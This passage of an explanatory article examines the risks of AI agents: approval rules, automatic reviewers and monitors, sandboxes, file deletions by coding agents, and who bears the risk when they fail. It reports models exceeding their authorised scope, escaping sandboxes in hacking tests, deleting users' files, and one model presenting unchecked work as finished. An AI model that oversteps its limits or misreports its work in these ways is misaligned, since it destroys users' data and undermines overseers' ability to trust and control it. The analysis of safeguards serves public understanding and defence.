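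In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the company did so because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

The Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's three cases began in tests of hacking ability, where the agents' task was to break into computer systems. Willison says the models lacked the extra guardrails that public products have. Someone who asks ChatGPT Work for a sales report isn't asking it to break into anything, so we can't use these incidents to estimate how often an office agent will exceed its authority. But they show that a sandbox is software with its own faults, which a capable agent may find. An office agent may also have less need to escape, because its user has already signed it in to the email account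 and the customer records.

### Who approves an action?

Permission rules are meant to stop an agent before it deletes the wrong machine or sends the wrong email. Their reliability depends on whether the harness or the model decides that an action needs approval. If the harness requires approval for every outgoing email, the model can't skip that step. Many products also rely on the model to judge when to ask, which is more flexible but less certain.

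OpenAI tests how well its models follow such confirmation rules when they operate a computer. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 98% for financial transactions, 99% for high-stakes communication and 93% for other actions that require confirmation. If the first score means that Sol fails to ask before 2% of payments, it has about a 64% chance of making at least one of 50 payments without asking (1 − 0.98^50). The real chance depends on how closely those payments resemble the test cases. For payments, a fixed rule in the harness is clearly better than relying on the model to ask, because a few unnecessary questions do less harm than one wrong transfer.

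Organisations can change approval rules for everyone who uses an agent. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* says that agents need human approval by default for actions that change something, but that an agent's builder can alter this. An employee using a colleague's agent may therefore not know which actions it can take without approval.

Human approval doesn't guarantee safety either, since most of Anthropic's paid testers approved an obviously dangerous command. An automatic reviewer doesn't get tired after 50 prompts, but it can allow a harmful action or block a harmless one. Because most actions are harmless, a reviewer with even a low rate of false alarms will block many of them.

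Suppose an agent requests 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. These numbers are invented, but the proportions are realistic enough for illustration. A reviewer that catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones will stop 9 harmful actions and about 100 harmless ones, so only about one in twelve blocked actions is harmful. A user who sees mostly false alarms may start overriding the reviewer or turn it off. Making the reviewer more lenient reduces false alarms but lets more harmful actions through.

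A reviewer's access to information matters as much as its strictness. Deleting `$HOME` may be harmless if the agent has just pointed `$HOME` to a temporary folder, but disastrous if that change failed. A reviewer can't tell which from the command alone. When OpenAI tested models that monitor other models, the monitors did substantially better if they could read the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. Reading only the reasoning was not enough either, because the evidence that Sol was presenting unchecked work as finished sometimes appeared only in its final message.

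Sottiaux said the Codex deletions usually happened without automatic review, which suggests that a reviewer might have stopped some of them. But the same users had also turned off the sandbox, so we can't tell how much each safeguard would have helped. Using both makes sense because each can stop deletions the other misses. The sandbox blocks deletions outside the working folder even if the reviewer misunderstands the command, and the reviewer may catch a bad deletion inside the folder, which the sandbox would allow.

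### Who pays when an agent makes a mistake?

In *How shifting risk to users makes Claude Code more powerful* (2026), the journalist Timothy Lee attributes the difference between Claude Code and a web chatbot to "a different philosophy about risk and responsibility" rather than to any single feature. He argues that Claude Code can do more because its users take on more of the risk.

Lee gives an example of what users gain from this. The writer Matt Yglesias, who is not a programmer, downloaded the data from the General Social Survey, a large American opinion survey, and put it in a folder for Claude Code. He could then ask questions in ordinary language, and Claude wrote the programs to answer them. If Claude had deleted the folder, Yglesias could have downloaded the data again. Davidov gave Cowork similarly useful access to his wife's photos, but nobody could have taken those again.

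OpenAI's statements about ChatGPT agent, its 2025 agent, support Lee's description. Altman called it experimental and unsuitable for high-risk uses. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* notes that OpenAI added protections, including confirmation before important actions, but left users to weigh the risks when deciding what information to provide.

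That is easier to defend for programmers than for the non-programmers who now use these products. A programmer who turns on full access can be expected to know what a delete command does and to keep a copy of the code elsewhere, though Guillemot had no daily backup. Someone who asks Cowork to tidy a desktop may not know that the agent uses a command line, or that files deleted there bypass the Trash. Such users take on a risk that the company understands much better than they do.

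The companies have taken back part of that risk. Cowork set up its sandbox without asking users to configure it, and now runs most new tasks on Anthropic's servers. A mistake there is less likely to destroy files on someone's own computer, though it can still affect email and other connected accounts. OpenAI treated the GPT-5.6 deletions as a fault it had to fix. But fixing a product doesn't restore lost files, and Davidov, Baude and Guillemot spent their own time recovering theirs through Apple, Dropbox and old records.

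Consent is harder to handle when an agent can access other people's data, because the person who accepts the risk may not be the one who suffers the loss. In August 2026, OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT on a Mac search Apple Messages, draft replies and send them. Sataua (2026) reports in *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* that the Mac's owner has to approve the access, but the people who wrote the messages don't and aren't notified.

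OpenAI says the plugin reads messages only when a request calls for them, and doesn't upload the whole history. Conversations stay on the Mac by default, but if the user stores them in the cloud, the relevant messages are stored there too. The security expert Paul Walsh compares the plugin to spyware. Dave Richardson of the security company Lookout finds that too strong, since the owner has to switch it on, but he also sees a significant risk to a channel people have treated as secure. Anyone can already forward a text or take a screenshot, but the plugin makes it possible to search years of conversations at once, and a friend who wrote something in confidence can't see or refuse the search.
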